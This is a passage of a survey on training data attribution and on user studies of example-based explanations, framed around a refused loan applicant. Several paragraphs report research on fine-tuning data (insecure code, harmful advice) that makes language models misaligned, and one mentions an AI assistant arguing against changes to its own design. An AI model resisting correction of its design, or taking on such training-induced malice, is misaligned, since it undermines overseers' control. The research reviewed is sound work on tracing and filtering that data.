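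The near-perfect score for gradient similarity is less impressive than it looks because the measure favours examples of the same class by construction. Hanawa and colleagues show that in logistic regression it is the product of two similarities, one between the inputs and one between the model's errors, and the second can never be negative for two examples with the same label. The dog photographs that helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a fish would fail the same-class test even if their influence scores were exactly right.

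Hanawa and colleagues accept this, because they treat plausibility and faithfulness as separate requirements. Their third test checks faithfulness by replacing the trained model with one whose parameters are random. If the ranking hardly changes, it depends little on what the model learned. Influence functions pass this test, while similarity of raw inputs fails by definition, even though it found an example of the right class two-thirds of the time.

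### Text that states a fact and text that teaches it

Most language model outputs have no class to check, so researchers began by reading the top-ranked passages. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, these passages changed with model size. One query was an AI assistant's explanation of why a proposed change to its own design would be a bad idea. The influential passages for a model with 810 million parameters merely shared some words with the query, while the top passage for one with 52 billion discussed how to design an artificial agent's objectives. Influence also carried over better between languages in the larger models. This evidence suggests that an applicant would find a larger model's list easier to understand, but the researchers judged relevance by reading examples, so they may have seen connections they hoped to find.

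Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured relevance on a large scale. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text and used 5,415 factual prompts, such as one asking which country Carleton College is in. Their method, TrackStar, compares gradients after correcting for curvature and scaling them to the same length, much as relative influence does. They checked whether any of the top ten passages for each prompt stated the fact, and whether training the finished model for one more step on a passage made the right answer more probable.

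BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model, was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that raised the probability of the answer. Many of TrackStar's passages did state the fact, while others only made the model more likely to produce certain names or kinds of answer. The gap between the two narrowed as models grew and were trained on more text.

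The extra training step is an imperfect measure because it shows what the model would learn from a passage now, and a passage that taught the model a fact during training may have little further effect. The results still rule out the simplest way of grading an influence list, which is to check whether it contains the answer.

The size of the pool also matters. TRAK, an older influence method, scored 0.401 when each query had only 300 distracting passages, on a scale where 1 means that a passage stating the fact always comes first. When Chang and colleagues had it search all 19.6 million sentences in the collection, the score fell to 0.001. A method whose top results look relevant in a small demonstration may not produce relevant results when it searches a full training set.

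### A check with the property under control

These studies did not establish where the model had learned the property. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) checked this before grading the methods. Its procedure has three steps.

1. Find every training sentence with a certain property and set it aside.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences. Keep only the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
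3. Rank the training sentences by influence on those items and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The models used the GPT-2 design, which is early and fairly small, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. Four of the properties were points of English grammar. Each test item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and the model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, so that whatever the two had in common would cancel out.

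The comparison covers three approximations to the influence function. GradSim does not correct for curvature, TrackStar corrects for it roughly, and K-FAC models it most closely. The table gives results for the largest amount of training text, with a pool of five million sentences for each property.

| Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy with and without the sentences | GradSim hit rate | TrackStar hit rate | K-FAC hit rate |
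|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 98.1%, 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0%, 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 58.7%, 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0%, 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on all four, but its hit rate ranged from nearly nine in ten to three in ten. The last row makes the weakest case for influence functions, because BM25 found a matching sentence every time. The two test sentences differ by one pronoun, so a keyword search can find a match just by looking for "himself".

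Factual knowledge was harder still. The facts linked two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and a sentence counted as a hit if it mentioned both. The best hit rate was 35% for a model trained on the openly licensed text and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. That is still far better than chance, since the sentences set aside for all the learned facts together, including many that named only one of the two entities, made up 1.2% of the Wikipedia text.

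Most of the misses were still related to the grammar being tested. For "The boy hurt himself", a typical miss resembled "The boy hurt his knee", which has no reflexive pronoun but matches "boy" with "his". For "anymore", the list included sentences that had only a negation or only a word like "anymore". A model could plausibly learn the grammar from sentences like these.

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues sorted K-FAC's top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model. Some sentences fit more than one description:

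- 66% mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France.
- 19% mentioned both.
- 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."
- A smaller share expressed the right relation, such as "capital of", about another place or about none.

Sentences with only one of the entities may rank highly because they are much more common than sentences with both, and a model trained on many mentions of "Paris" may favour it as an answer before learning anything about France. The fragments rank highly because every gradient is scaled to the same length. This scaling stops outliers from dominating, the problem Barshan and colleagues described, but it creates a milder problem by making a single name count for more in a very short text.

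An odd-looking training sentence can also affect the output. When the researchers removed sentences about certain facts, the model began to answer some other questions correctly. They suggest that removing "Warsaw" as a competing answer lets the model answer "Prague" when asked for the Czech capital. If so, sentences about Warsaw influenced the answer about Prague, but a hit rate would count them as misses.

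Using paired sentences makes the results look somewhat better than they otherwise would. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar lists for the first and third rows of the table and for facts, but much less relevant ones for "anymore" and "himself". Language model users who want to know where a paragraph came from seldom have a matching incorrect version to compare it with. The loan applicant does have a clear comparison, since the alternative to a refusal is an approval.

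Some of the figures are also imprecise. When Sindlinger and colleagues checked their filter for questions like "Which girls ran?" by hand, 62% of the sentences it picked out belonged there, and it missed 38% of those that did. The row for "anymore" is based on 33 test items. Each model was trained only once, although influence scores vary between training runs. The main result probably holds despite these problems, because hit rates were generally higher for items that the model had learned from the marked sentences than for items it had not learned. The rankings therefore reflect something about learning, but usually not all ten examples display the property.

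### Readable lists and faithful lists

Suppose the bank finds that two of its ten files look nothing like the applicant's. Replacing them with the next two that do would make the list easier to understand, and the applicant would be more likely to accept it. But if the two original files did push the model towards refusal, the bank would be removing part of the true explanation.

How much this reduces faithfulness depends on how the bank filters. Barshan and colleagues measured this reduction for their own method. For each of 100 test digits, they removed the top-ranked training example, retrained the model, and recorded how much the loss on the digit rose.

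| Example removed | Rise in loss on the query | Shift in the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Top by influence | 0.0106 | 0.039 |
| Top by relative influence | 0.0084 | 0.004 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 |

Compared with the most influential example, the example chosen by relative influence had about four-fifths of the effect on the query, a difference within the margin of error, and about a tenth of the effect on the rest of the model. The nearest neighbour, which would make the most natural-looking explanation, had less than half the most influential example's effect on the query.

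Relative influence therefore seems a good tradeoff, at least for simple models. Readability is not its only justification, since dividing by the overall effect favours files whose influence is specific to this applicant. The bank only has to describe the list as the files whose influence on his case is unusually strong relative to their influence on the model, not as the most influential files.

Filtering by appearance is harder to defend. Requiring every file to end in default, or to resemble the applicant's, improves the list's score on a content check without making the list a more accurate explanation. It could also discard influential examples. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which Dai and co-authors identified, for 15 points of grammar, the most influential sentences that did not display the grammatical feature. Removing these sentences and retraining lowered accuracy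 more than removing the same number of random sentences. A content filter would have deleted them from the explanation as irrelevant.

Some developers list training examples that resemble the output without claiming that they caused it, as with the similarity search in the Steerling language model. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Steerling organises its internal representations around concepts people can understand, so the nearest training examples tend to share a recognisable subject with the output. Such a list is reasonable for someone who wants background reading on a response, but a poor choice for an auditor who needs to know whether a particular document affected it.

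An odd example near the top of the ranking may reflect a real but unexpected effect, a quirk of normalisation, or estimation error. Reading the example can't show which, so its oddness isn't evidence that the explanation is accurate. The retraining test described earlier can distinguish these causes, but few people can run it. Barshan and colleagues suggest that a data scientist looking for faulty records may want both the normalised and unnormalised rankings, since the outliers that make a bad explanation for a customer are often the records that need correcting.

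### Naming what the examples share

Even when all ten files in a list are obviously relevant, the reader has to guess which of their features mattered. Several methods try to identify those features.

AIDE, a method published in 2024, uses contrasts to narrow down which shared features mattered. It separates influential examples that support a prediction from those that oppose it, and divides each group by whether they do so directly or by contrast. In the loan case, it might place defaulters with large debts beside a borrower with a similar income and small debts who repaid. The reader still has to infer that debt made the difference, but has fewer possible explanations to consider. The contrast is weaker when the borrowers differ in several ways at once, as real borrowers usually do. AIDE also selects examples according to whether the user wants to understand a correct prediction, investigate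 a wrong one or clear up a doubtful one. Its developers tested it on image and text classifiers and with users.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* marks the part of each training example that mattered. The method first scores a training image by gradient similarity, then calculates how much that score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The resulting heat map on the training image depends on the query. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, the map highlights the person when the query shows a person and the dog when the query shows a dog.

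The researchers tested the maps on 1,000 pairs of images. They blanked out all but the highest-scoring pixels of a training image and trained the network for one more step on what remained. Keeping the top fifth of the pixels lowered the loss on the query by 0.078, while keeping a random fifth raised it by 0.083. The network had not yet seen these training images, so the experiment shows that the map finds pixels the network can learn from, but not that it finds the pixels the network did learn from.

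Their most convincing demonstration used a planted fault. They added a red square to the corner of every training photograph of a sheep and to no photographs of cows. The network learned to rely on the square and often mistook sheep without one for cows. An ordinary heat map of a misjudged photograph highlighted the sheep, which didn't explain the error because the cause was the missing square. The most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the heat maps of those images highlighted the squares. Given only a list of the images, a busy developer might have noticed the sheep and overlooked the squares. The same idea applied to loan files would mark the entry in each old file that affected the applicant's score.

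A wider property, such as a hostile tone, has no particular location in an example. To handle such properties, *Concept Influence* starts from a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait, such as "evil", and estimates which training examples strengthened it. A standard influence function instead estimates which examples made one response more likely. In the *Concept Influence* formula, the gradient of activity along that direction replaces the gradient of the loss on the query.

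To test Concept Influence, the researchers fine-tuned language models on four datasets, each half harmless examples and half harmful ones, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. They ranked the examples, removed the top-ranked ones, retrained, and had another language model rate the result for evil from 0 to 100. Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. For the insecure code data, training on the whole set produced a score of about 1, while training on only the most influential part produced a score roughly ten times higher.

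The method can also identify groups of examples. In one case, a fine-tuned model had answered a question about revenge with advice on buying and using a weapon, mixed with remarks on identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence pointed to examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. The second set sounds much more like an explanation, but the user had specified the trait in advance. It explains the source of the model's malicious behavior in general, while the first set may fairly explain that particular answer. The group labels came from a tool built on a different language model, so they describe how that model groups the texts rather than how the fine-tuned model does.

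On ordinary data, the advantage was less clear. When the researchers filtered a real collection of conversations, the best result came from a much simpler method, which measured how strongly each example activated the "evil" direction without estimating influence. Training on only the 5% of the data that this method ranked safest matched the full dataset's score for following instructions and reduced the evil score from about 2.3 to 0.8. But the method sometimes failed completely when the harmful data looked unlike the behaviour it caused, as with mistakes in school mathematics.

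Influential examples may share a property that each has only to a moderate degree. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) found that many of its influential examples involved questions with no available answer, often paired with a response that failed to say so. The researchers located a direction for "unanswerable" inside the model and measured every training example against it. Examples at both ends of the influence ranking scored well above average but not highest, so a search for the clearest cases of unanswerable questions would have missed them. Rewriting the responses in these examples changed the model's behaviour far more than deleting the examples did, which suggests that the ranking had found examples that could have trained the model toward different behaviours, depending on the response.

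Sometimes researchers cannot find what the top-ranked examples have in common. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence scores to select training examples that made language models more or less misaligned, and retraining confirmed that the selection worked. Influence correlated somewhat with how wrong and how assertive the advice was, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence score. The researchers could not explain why the highly ranked examples were influential.

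## Experiments on whether examples help people understand and decide

Researchers test whether training examples help people by showing them the examples and observing how they use them. Some researchers measure accuracy, meaning how often people decide correctly or how close their estimates come to the true value. Others measure comprehension, meaning how well people can tell what the model does and why. Many also measure reliance, the share of cases in which people follow the model, which is desirable only when the model is right.

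### What participants saw

Most of these experiments showed people similar examples, not influential ones. The results show how people reason from past cases, and some of those findings should also apply to lists ranked by influence. But people can usually see why a similar example was chosen, while an influential one may look irrelevant. In 2023, Poché and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how influential examples affect trust and called for user studies.

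Experiments with influence-ranked lists are rare and small. *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2019) gave people records of influential water pipes. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) tested graduate students with influential film reviews. Three later studies instead used examples similar to the case being judged. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) asked people to estimate house prices and salaries. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) asked them to approve or reject loans. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) had them guess people's incomes and classify short biographies.

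| Study | Participants | Examples on display | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 22, mostly researchers and students | The ten most influential pipes, the ten least influential, or both | Influence |
| *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* | 9 graduate students in the field | Influential film reviews | Relative influence |
| Zhang and colleagues | 330 people recruited online | One to four houses or jobs, with the true value and the model's estimate | Similarity |
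| Cau and Spano | 288 people recruited online | Three loan applications, with the model's prediction for each | Similarity |
| Chen and colleagues | 26, mostly used to machine learning | Two similar cases, with the model's prediction and the true answer | Similarity |

### Lists ranked by influence

The film review experiment gives the clearest evidence against a bare list. The researchers altered the training reviews so that a classifier would learn a false cue. In one version they inserted one of six neutral adjectives into the positive reviews, and the classifier learned to associate those adjectives with praise. Other versions used common first names, or male pronouns in positive reviews and female pronouns in negative ones. Nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning then tried to identify the cue from ten reviews that the classifier had misclassified. Each student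 did this three times, with a different cue and a different kind of explanation each time. They could also type in their own text and see how the classifier labeled it.

| Explanation | Students' accuracy in identifying the habit | Queries to the classifier | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Important words marked in the misjudged review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
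| Influential training reviews with important words marked | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students gave up early when they saw only the influential reviews. Reviews can be long, and the screen didn't show which words had mattered. Choosing better examples might not have helped much, because the reviews were ranked by relative influence, which already keeps most outliers off the list. Marking the words did help. Students then queried the classifier more than four times as often, perhaps because they had a guess to test. With nine participants the exact percentages mean little, but the contrast is large. An applicant refused by a bank would be worse off than these students, since he knows less about models and cannot query the bank's model.

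Zhou and colleagues got a more favourable result, but they measured trust. Their participants played the manager of a water company, deciding whether to replace a pipe that a model predicted would fail within the next year. The researchers told them that the model was either 90% or 55% accurate, then showed them the ten most influential training pipes, the ten least influential, both sets, or none. A single chart showed each pipe as a line crossing axes for size, length, age and past failures, with thicker lines for more influential pipes. After each decision, participants rated their trust in the prediction from 1 to 9.

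For the 90% model, people trusted the prediction more when they saw the ten most influential pipes than when they saw none or the ten least influential. For the 55% model, the display made no significant difference. The researchers had told participants which model was poor, so this apparently sensible response may not have come from the examples. Zhou and colleagues also did not report whether people made better decisions about the pipes. Extra trust does harm when a prediction is wrong, which happens one time in ten even with the 90% model.

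The comparison with the ten least influential pipes is also hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues describe these as the pipes least similar to the one in question. If the scores could be negative, however, the lowest-ranked pipes would be the ones that counted most strongly against the prediction, and people would have had a good reason to trust it less.

Neither experiment compared influence-ranked examples with merely similar ones. *A Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods* (de Kruif, 2023) did, and 20 friends and relatives preferred the influence-ranked sets about two-thirds of the time, but the study recorded only their preferences. Ranking by influence takes far more computation than a simple search for similar cases, and whether it helps people decide better remains untested.

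### Comparing a case with its neighbours

Estate agents value a house by looking up the prices of similar houses, which they call comparables, and adjusting for the differences. Zhang and colleagues turned this practice into a way of explaining a model's estimates. Each of their 330 participants valued either houses or software developers' salaries, using one of four kinds of explanation:

- plain examples, with an average of their true values that gave more weight to the more similar ones;
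- examples with a linear regression, a straight-line formula fitted to them;
- examples with linear adjustments, which corrected each value for its differences from the query by using a straight-line approximation of the model;
- examples with stepwise adjustments, which changed each example into the query bit by bit and followed the model's own estimates along the way.

In one case from the interface, the house to be valued has 910 square feet of living space, and a similar house with 1,180 square feet sold for $600,000. Reducing the second house to 910 square feet takes $76,800 off its price. Raising its condition from 3 to 4 adds $2,800, and moving it from 2.39 to 2.34 miles from downtown adds $44,800, which gives an adjusted price of $570,700. Another house sold for $710,000, and its adjusted price is $662,300. The weighted average of the two adjusted prices is $620,200.

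These steps let a reader check the model as well as the price. It is hard to believe that a twentieth of a mile is worth $44,800, but someone who saw only the two sale prices would have no reason to question it.

Participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. The researchers took the middle of the range as the participant's estimate and the width as a measure of confidence. Plain examples did no better or worse than either linear method. Stepwise adjustments led to smaller errors and narrower ranges than the other three methods. They also scored better on a combined measure that rewards a narrow range only if it lies close to the true value, so the extra confidence was mostly justified.

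All four groups had examples, so examples alone cannot explain the improvement. The successful group also learned how the model's estimate changed as an example was turned step by step into the query, which is close to a chain of counterfactual explanations. For the refused applicant, this would mean taking one defaulter's file, replacing first the debts and then the income with his own, and reporting the predicted risk after each change.

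The method suits similar examples better than influential ones. In a simulation without participants, Zhang and colleagues found that all four kinds of explanation became less accurate as the examples became less similar to the query. An influential file that looks nothing like the applicant's would need many large adjustments, and the reader would learn little from it beyond the model's estimate for the applicant.

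The experiment also measured how well participants estimated a house's actual sale price, which is narrower than measuring whether they understood the model. They were not asked to predict the model's output for another house. The stepwise method clearly improved their estimates. It may also have taught them how the model works, but a person can copy a well-adjusted price without learning anything about the model.

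### How many examples people can use

Zhang and colleagues gave every participant some cases with one example and others with two, three or four. Errors fell clearly from one example to two. They fell slightly further with a third, but that drop was not significant at the researchers' strict threshold. Errors rose with a fourth. Participants gave narrower ranges with two examples than with one, but a third or fourth example made no further difference.

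The limit seems to be people's ability to use the examples. In the simulation, where a computer did the averaging, estimates kept improving as the number of examples rose from one to eight. A person has to compare each house with the query on six attributes, remember the result and reconcile it with the others. Among 25 students who thought aloud while using the system, some relied on only the closest one or two houses. One said two were enough because the third differed in so many ways. Another stopped opening the detailed adjustments, especially when there were three or four examples.

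The best number of examples may differ for other tasks. Valuing a house requires arithmetic, while a loan officer only has to approve or refuse. A good chart might also let people take in more examples at once. Zhou and colleagues tried this with ten pipes but did not test smaller numbers. But someone given ten separate loan files will probably study two or three, so the order of the files matters a great deal.

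This is a problem for influence lists, because reversing a decision often takes dozens or hundreds of training examples. Shortening the list to suit the reader makes it even less complete. It would be better for the bank to show two or three files and state how many others had a similar effect.

### Going along with a wrong prediction

Cau and Spano's experiment is the closest to the refused applicant's case. Its 288 participants judged real loan applications, each described by 11 details such as income and credit history. One group worked without AI. A second saw a model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy of 83%. Four more groups also saw one type of explanation each: three similar applications, a chart of how much each detail counted, an "if-then" rule, or three counterfactual versions of the application. Everyone practised on eight loans with feedback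 and then judged eight more without it.

Cau and Spano chose the final eight loans so that the model was wrong about three of them. They wanted to see how readily people would follow bad advice.

| Model's prediction | Stated confidence | Participants who agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Right (two loans) | High | 85% and 90% |
| Right (three loans) | Low | 44%, 56% and 71% |
| Wrong (two loans) | High | 73% and 85% |
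| Wrong (one loan) | Low | 72% |

People accepted the wrong predictions about three-quarters of the time. Their accuracy over the eight loans averaged about 52%, little better than guessing and worse than the 62.5% they would have achieved by always agreeing with the model. The loans were deliberately difficult, so the figures do not show how people would do with an ordinary batch. Still, the results show that a human decision-maker may offer little protection against a model's mistakes.

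No explanation improved accuracy significantly in the planned analysis. Counterfactuals came closest, with a p-value of 0.015 against a threshold of 0.01, followed by the chart of details at 0.035. Similar examples had no measurable effect on accuracy, on reliance or on how difficult people found the task. Yet they were displayed in almost the same way as counterfactuals, as three rows of loan details with the differences from the current application highlighted. A likely reason is that a counterfactual row contains only changes that would reverse the decision, while a similar borrower differs from the applicant in ways that may not matter.

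In a follow-up analysis, Cau and Spano report that counterfactuals increased reliance on correct predictions but tended to lower accuracy when the model was right. These claims contradict each other, because agreeing with a correct prediction is the same as answering correctly. The reported coefficients make more sense if counterfactuals mainly helped people reject wrong predictions and changed little otherwise. That effect would be useful, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of three wrong predictions and needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

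Other researchers have found that examples can make overreliance worse. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa and colleagues, 2021) compared rules and examples as explanations for a system's advice on managing diabetes. Both persuaded people to follow the advice even when it was incorrect, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation. In an earlier experiment on stock trading, which Cau and Spano summarise, people followed a confident but mistaken model more often when its predictions were explained with examples than with rules or feature attributions.

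A loan officer who sees three similar applications that the model would also refuse may take them as three independent reasons to refuse this one, although all four decisions come from the same model. If the model wrongly penalises people who rent their homes, it probably does so in all four cases.

### When examples expose a doubtful output

The best counterargument to these results is that examples can also show that a model is unreliable. Chen and colleagues found this in a study of 26 participants who thought aloud as they worked. Participants decided no better with feature attributions than alone, and were more likely to accept wrong predictions. When they saw two similar training examples, they accepted fewer wrong predictions and did better than either people or the model alone, a result that few experiments on explanations have found.

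Much of the difference from the loan experiment is probably due to what participants were shown. Chen and colleagues showed both the model's prediction and the true answer for each example, so participants could see when the model had been wrong about a similar case. Cau and Spano showed only the model's prediction. Suppose the model refuses an applicant, and it would also have refused the two most similar borrowers in its data, who both repaid. A loan officer who sees that they repaid has a good reason to overrule the model, but to one who sees only the predictions, the same two borrowers look like support for the refusal.

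Chen and colleagues also noticed that examples interfered less with people's natural way of forming an opinion than feature attributions did. Participants could form a view of a case, then use the examples to test it or to learn which features mattered. With a chart of feature weights, they had to judge whether the weights were sensible, which is difficult for anyone who doesn't already know what the weights should be.

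Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants used true values in a similar way. One saw that the model had undervalued every similar house, so he raised his own estimate above the model's. Another found the errors unhelpful because some estimates were too high and others too low. Examples can thus reveal a consistent mistake among similar cases, but two or three will often show no clear pattern.

The evidence for this benefit is limited. Chen and colleagues' analysis of decisions was exploratory, and nearly three-quarters of their participants either used machine-learning tools often or considered themselves experts. The researchers acknowledge that thinking aloud may have made participants pay more attention than usual. They also cite work by Wang and Yin, who found examples less effective than feature attributions at helping people follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is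 wrong.

Examples from the training data can also make a model look more reliable than it is, because a model usually performs better on cases it has learned from than on new ones. A large neural network may fit its training data almost perfectly, and then it would look trustworthy on every neighbour shown on the screen. The bank could instead show past cases that it had kept out of training. These would give a fairer picture of the model's reliability, but they could not have caused its decision, since the model never learned from them.

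Ranking by influence may create the opposite problem. Influence functions tend to rank examples that the model fits badly highest, so if a bank showed the model's prediction beside each influential file, a sound refusal might look doubtful.

Similar examples can also provide a warning that influential ones cannot. In several studies that Chen and colleagues review, people detected errors by noticing that the retrieved examples did not resemble the query. If the closest borrower in the bank's records is nothing like the applicant, the model had little relevant training data and its prediction deserves less trust. A dissimilar borrower on a list of influential examples does not justify this conclusion, because influential examples need not resemble the applicant.

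### Pictures, tables and expertise

People can compare two photographs at a glance but must compare two loan files number by number, which may explain why examples have done fairly well in some experiments with images. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had people work with a model that classified photographs. Heat maps of the important parts of an image were no more effective overall than the nearest training images. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people who used heat maps with the model did worse than the model alone. This result is stronger evidence against heat maps than for examples, but it suggests that a simple search for similar pictures is a reasonable baseline for judging other explanations.

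Example images do not always improve decisions, though. Tschandl and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition*, tested several kinds of AI support on 302 people who diagnosed photographs of skin lesions. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the system gave a probability for each possible diagnosis, but did not improve when it retrieved similar images with known diagnoses. Probabilities give the model's prediction directly, while a doctor shown similar images has to work out what they suggest as a group, and two lesions can look alike yet have different diagnoses.

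In that study, the least experienced clinicians gained the most from good AI support, but faulty support misled even experts, so experts may also need protection from overreliance.

Knowledge of the subject and knowledge of machine learning may also help in different ways. The graduate students in the film review experiment understood classifiers well but still learned almost nothing from influential examples alone. One tester of the house-price system, who had valuation experience, chose to rely on personal judgement when given plain examples, because the examples showed true values rather than a model's output. Cau and Spano's participants rated their experience with loan applications at 1.8 out of 5 on average, so the loan experiment is better evidence of how an applicant might read the examples than of how a professional would. An experienced loan officer might notice at once that a borrower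 in the examples had a guarantor and the applicant does not.

### How researchers measure understanding

Whether an explanation appears to help can depend on what an experiment measures. In Van der Waa and colleagues' diabetes experiment, rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system but did not improve their decisions. The comprehension results therefore favor rules over examples, but the performance results give no reason to recommend either.

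Researchers often test explanations with a proxy task, in which people look at an explanation and predict the AI's output. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared this approach with having people make actual decisions about the nutritional content of meals. Neither results on the proxy task nor people's stated trust and preferences predicted how well they would decide with the AI's help. Asking users whether they like a list of examples therefore cannot establish that the list helps them.

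This weakens the comprehension results in the loan experiment. Cau and Spano asked participants how much they agreed that the explanation was easy to understand, and the average answer was 3.7 out of 5. Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature attributions, although counterfactuals came closest to improving their accuracy. Nobody tested whether the people who found similar examples easy to understand could say what those examples implied about the model. Cau and Spano cite another experiment in which explanations that people found easy were better understood but also more misleading.

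One reason is that people fill in what an explanation leaves out. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The explanations were feature attributions, counterfactuals and curves showing how the score would change with a single feature. Participants generally read correctly what the explanations contained, but when they wanted information that was missing, they often invented an answer without realising it. For example, some used the shape of a curve to judge how important a feature was, which the curve could not show.

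Participants often kept their original misreading even after the researchers gave them more information, first in a dashboard with all the explanations and then through a chatbot that chose a suitable explanation for each question. The researchers then built a chatbot that stated what the current explanation could not establish, and why, before offering another one. In an online experiment with 316 people, this version significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

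Xuan and colleagues did not test training examples, but a list of ten loan files leaves even more for the reader to infer. An applicant who sees that seven of the ten borrowers were self-employed may conclude that the bank refused him because he is self-employed. The list could include a note that the files do not establish this, and he could then check his guess against a feature attribution or counterfactual explanation.

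## Interviews, surveys and tools: the appeal to non-specialists

People may want to see training examples whether or not the examples improve their decisions. A rejected loan applicant might trust ten real files from past applicants more than a score, and a bank might show them for that reason. Researchers have used interviews, surveys and fairness ratings to look for this appeal. Most asked about past cases in general or about similar cases, and only a survey of developers covered examples ranked by their effect on a model.

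### What people who work with models ask for

For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning. Six built models and four used them, two in human resources and two in health care. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, looking for people in fields that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. None of the ten had known of training data attribution before the study, so their opinions were first impressions.

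In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that users were open to training data as a means of explanation, but a year later they wrote of the same interviews that training data was generally not interesting to people who only use a system. What the users asked for partly explains the difference. Those who worked with chatbots wanted more information about their request, or help asking a better question. A doctor wanted to see similar cases to judge how far to trust the model. A search engine or an explanation that shows similar examples could meet these needs without identifying which data affected the output.

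The doctor also had very little time and called looking into the training data "a luxury". Heat maps on lung scans had already disappointed this doctor, because a highlighted patch and the diagnosis "atelectasis", a partial collapse of the lung, did not explain why the model had preferred that diagnosis to fluid around the lung. The doctor wanted the two diagnoses contrasted, and a list of influential scans would not obviously do that either.

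All four users dealt with these systems in their jobs. The study included nobody subject to a decision, such as a refused borrower or a rejected job candidate.

The developers had better reasons to care about training data. They mostly used standard models and spent their time on the data, where they found wrong labels, missing entries, outdated records and measurements in the wrong unit. One hoped that attribution would save time by identifying faulty data. Another doubted that a single example from a large dataset would reveal much, and wanted to look at whole collections instead. The same developer used explanations to win customers over to a model, which requires an explanation to be convincing but not necessarily true.

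In 2024 Nguyen and colleagues followed up with a survey of 31 people who had built models. Participants tried a mock-up of a debugging tool in two imaginary jobs, one on an app that identifies birds and one on credit scoring. In each job, the tool showed a mistake by the model alongside relevant training examples. Participants defined "relevant" by choosing a change to the training data and a measure of the model's behaviour, and they also chose how many examples to see, from one to ten. They then submitted the settings they found most useful for understanding the mistake.

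| Choice | Bird app (30 answers) | Credit scoring (31 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Change: remove the examples | 33% | 42% |
| Change: relabel them | 30% | 16% |
| Change: give them more weight | 37% | 42% |
| Measure: loss | 60% | 35% |
| Measure: probability of the predicted answer | 10% | 42% |
| Measure: probability of the correct answer | 30% | 23% |
| Number: ten examples | 67% | 61% |

Nguyen and colleagues report no statistically significant preference for any change or any measure. That seems too cautious for the bird app, where 18 people chose the loss and only three chose the probability of the predicted answer. A chi-squared test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.003, before any correction for multiple tests. But the preference didn't carry over to credit scoring. Some participants found a probability easier to read when there were only two possible answers, and preferred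 the loss for birds because they thought it took all the species into account.

The change people preferred depended on what they thought had gone wrong. Those who suspected that the training photographs were too similar wanted to add new ones, which the tool could only imitate by giving existing examples ten times the weight. Nobody chose the field's usual definition, which is how removing one example changes the loss. In eleven answers, people combined removal and loss, but for a group of examples.

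The clearest preference was for ten examples, which received 39 of the 61 answers. Nobody asked for one or two. Participants said that a group gave them a better overview of the mistake and let them check their suspicions, although some wanted it small enough to manage. Ten was also the most that the tool allowed, a limit the researchers set to save computation, so the survey doesn't show whether people would have asked for more. Some participants submitted whichever setting improved the model most, and they may have favoured ten because changing ten examples usually has a larger effect than changing one. That is a good reason for a developer to alter ten examples, but it doesn't mean people should be given ten to read. In the house-price experiment, lay readers gained little from a third example and did worse with a fourth.

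### Which explanations people prefer

Laypeople often like examples too. In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues collected 4,970 answers from 455 people recruited online. For each question, participants saw a model's classification and chose the better of two explanations for it. One of the methods compared showed the nearest training examples, chosen by similarity in the network's internal features rather than by influence.

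| Material | Comparisons won by nearest examples | Comparisons won by the most popular alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 89.6% | 50.8% (heat map) |
| Heartbeat recordings | 84.8% | 42.0% (heat map) |
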